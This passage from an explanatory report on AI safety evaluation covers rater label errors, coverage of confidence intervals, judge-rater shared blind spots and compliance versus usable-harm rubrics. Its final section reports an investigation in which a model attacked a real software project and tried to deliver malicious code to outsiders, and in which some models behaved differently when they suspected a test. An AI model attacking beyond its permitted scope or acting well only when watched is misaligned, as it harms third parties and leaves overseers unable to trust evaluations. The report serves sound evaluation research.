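Systematic errors, by contrast, can leave the width of the interval unchanged. Suppose all raters score harm 1 point too low, and the developer fits a model to their ratings to turn the judge's output into a prediction. The model learns the same bias, so the calibration errors look as small as before and the margin stays at ±0.82. The interval then contains the careful rating only 36% of the time.

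If the prediction doesn't share the raters' bias, the bias causes a large calibration error, which widens the interval. This matches the paper's simulations. Labels that were too high reduced coverage below the target when the model had been fitted to them, but not when it had been fitted to correct ones. Coverage also fell when errors pulled every rating toward the average, as happens if raters avoid the ends of a scale.

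The simulation most relevant to safety replaced labels of the rarest class with the label of the most common class, and this also lowered coverage. Raters make this kind of error when they overlook harm in a set of mostly harmless answers.

Einbinder and colleagues show that no coverage guarantee holds across every kind of label error and every nonconformity score, but a limit on the number of errors does give a bound. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, an interval that contains the recorded label 95% of the time contains the correct one at least 90% of the time. This coverage is marginal, meaning it is averaged over all answers, so the misses can still include every harmful answer.

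Random rater errors can also bias a benchmark rate. If 1% of answers are harmful and raters mislabel a random 2% of all answers, they will call about 3% harmful. PPI would estimate that 3% accurately, and its interval would shrink around a value about three times the true rate. In the simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, rater error had only a modest effect on the choice of judge but a significant effect on estimated rates.

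### Harm that people and the judge both miss

The worst case is an error that raters and the judge share. Suppose 9% of 5,000 answers are harmful. Raters and the judge both flag 5% of the answers as harmful, but both miss the other 4%, which contain dangerous chemistry. They agree on every answer, so all calibration errors are zero and each prediction set contains only the judge's verdict. Even if people labeled all 5,000 answers, they would report a rate of 5%, with a usual 95% interval of about 4.4% to 5.6%.

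Some human errors follow a pattern. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations where most human raters and most language models disagreed about the user's intent, and found two systematic kinds of human mistake. Better training would probably reduce one of them, according to the paper. If the experts in the DICES data were right, the crowd's errors were also mostly in one direction, with far more unsafe conversations missed than safe ones flagged.

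Replacing human raters with several models can make labels more consistent without making them correct. For conversations about non-violent crime in the same 2026 paper, three human raters disagreed on 30% of intent labels, while three frontier models given a detailed written definition disagreed on 8%. But the models may sometimes agree because they make the same mistakes, as judges can.

Training could make the problem worse because, as with training against a judge, a system rewarded for human approval would probably produce more answers whose faults people overlook. If the judge also learned from human ratings, it could miss the same faults.

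Checking only the answers where people and the judge disagree can't reveal errors they both make. To find harm that both missed, specialists need to check a random sample of the answers that both considered harmless. If they check 100 and find no harm, the rate of harm among such answers is below about 3% with 95% confidence, provided the specialists are right. For some kinds of harm, a practical test such as running the code from a cyberattack answer in an isolated environment can replace opinion.

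### Compliance and usable harm

Even perfect labels measure only what the rubric, the written instructions for raters, defines. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful even if it only partly complied with a harmful request. Under a rubric for usable harm, raters would instead judge whether the answer would help someone carry out the request.

A system's compliance rate can be much higher than the rate at which it gives working instructions. Suppose it complies with 40 of 100 requests for help with a weapon, but only ten of those answers contain working instructions. A judge that perfectly reproduces compliance labels gives a score of 40%, and collecting more compliance labels would not reveal the 10%. An answer can also open with a refusal and then give the dangerous details, so a rubric based on refusals would miss it.

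The compliance rate shows whether the system's safeguards worked, which matters if a more capable successor has the same safeguards. The rate of usable harm is closer to the present risk, but rating usable harm takes expertise. A developer can get both rates by having specialists apply the second rubric to a random sample of the answers. PPI can then estimate the rate of usable harm, using the compliance verdicts in place of the judge's verdicts.

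Prompt labels are an even poorer substitute. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* covers 41,944 prompt-answer pairs, of which only 1,535 (3.7%) were harmful. Most disagreements between prompt labels and labels for the full exchange were safe answers to prompts labeled malicious.

The choice of criterion affects automated graders too. On the answers in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the accuracy-based measure agreed best with the safety judge WildGuard, with a kappa of 0.67. Two pairs of safety judges had kappas of only 0.47 and 0.48. Trends averaged over many answers were still generally similar, so the choice of criterion may affect the reported rate more than the broad pattern.

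### Behavior outside the test

A reference label describes a recorded answer, but the system may behave differently when it isn't being tested. The UK AI Security Institute investigated this after Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. For the institute's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

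Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and later Anthropic models in 0% to 1%. The later models were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether they respect their limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say with confidence whether the later models are better aligned or just better at recognizing the test. More accurate labels wouldn't help, because they would describe what the models did in these runs, and the uncertainty is about why they did it.

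A system can also look worse than it is if it recognizes a simulation and takes actions there that it would avoid in reality. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

A model's answers can also differ from its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 with all 16 pieces usually said that an attack would cause real harm, yet it continued the attack in every run. A benchmark that graded only those answers would have marked most of them correct and missed the attacks.

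A benchmark can greatly understate how often a system gives harmful answers in use. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 5% of requests, except those it treats as possible tests, where it gives none. If it treats 95% of benchmark prompts as possible tests, its true rate of harmful answers on the benchmark is 0.25%. If it does so in only 10% of real conversations with similar requests, the rate in use is 4.5%. Correct labels for the benchmark answers would confirm the 0.25% rate. Measuring the 4.5% rate would require labels for a random sample of those real conversations, which a developer can collect only once people are using the system.
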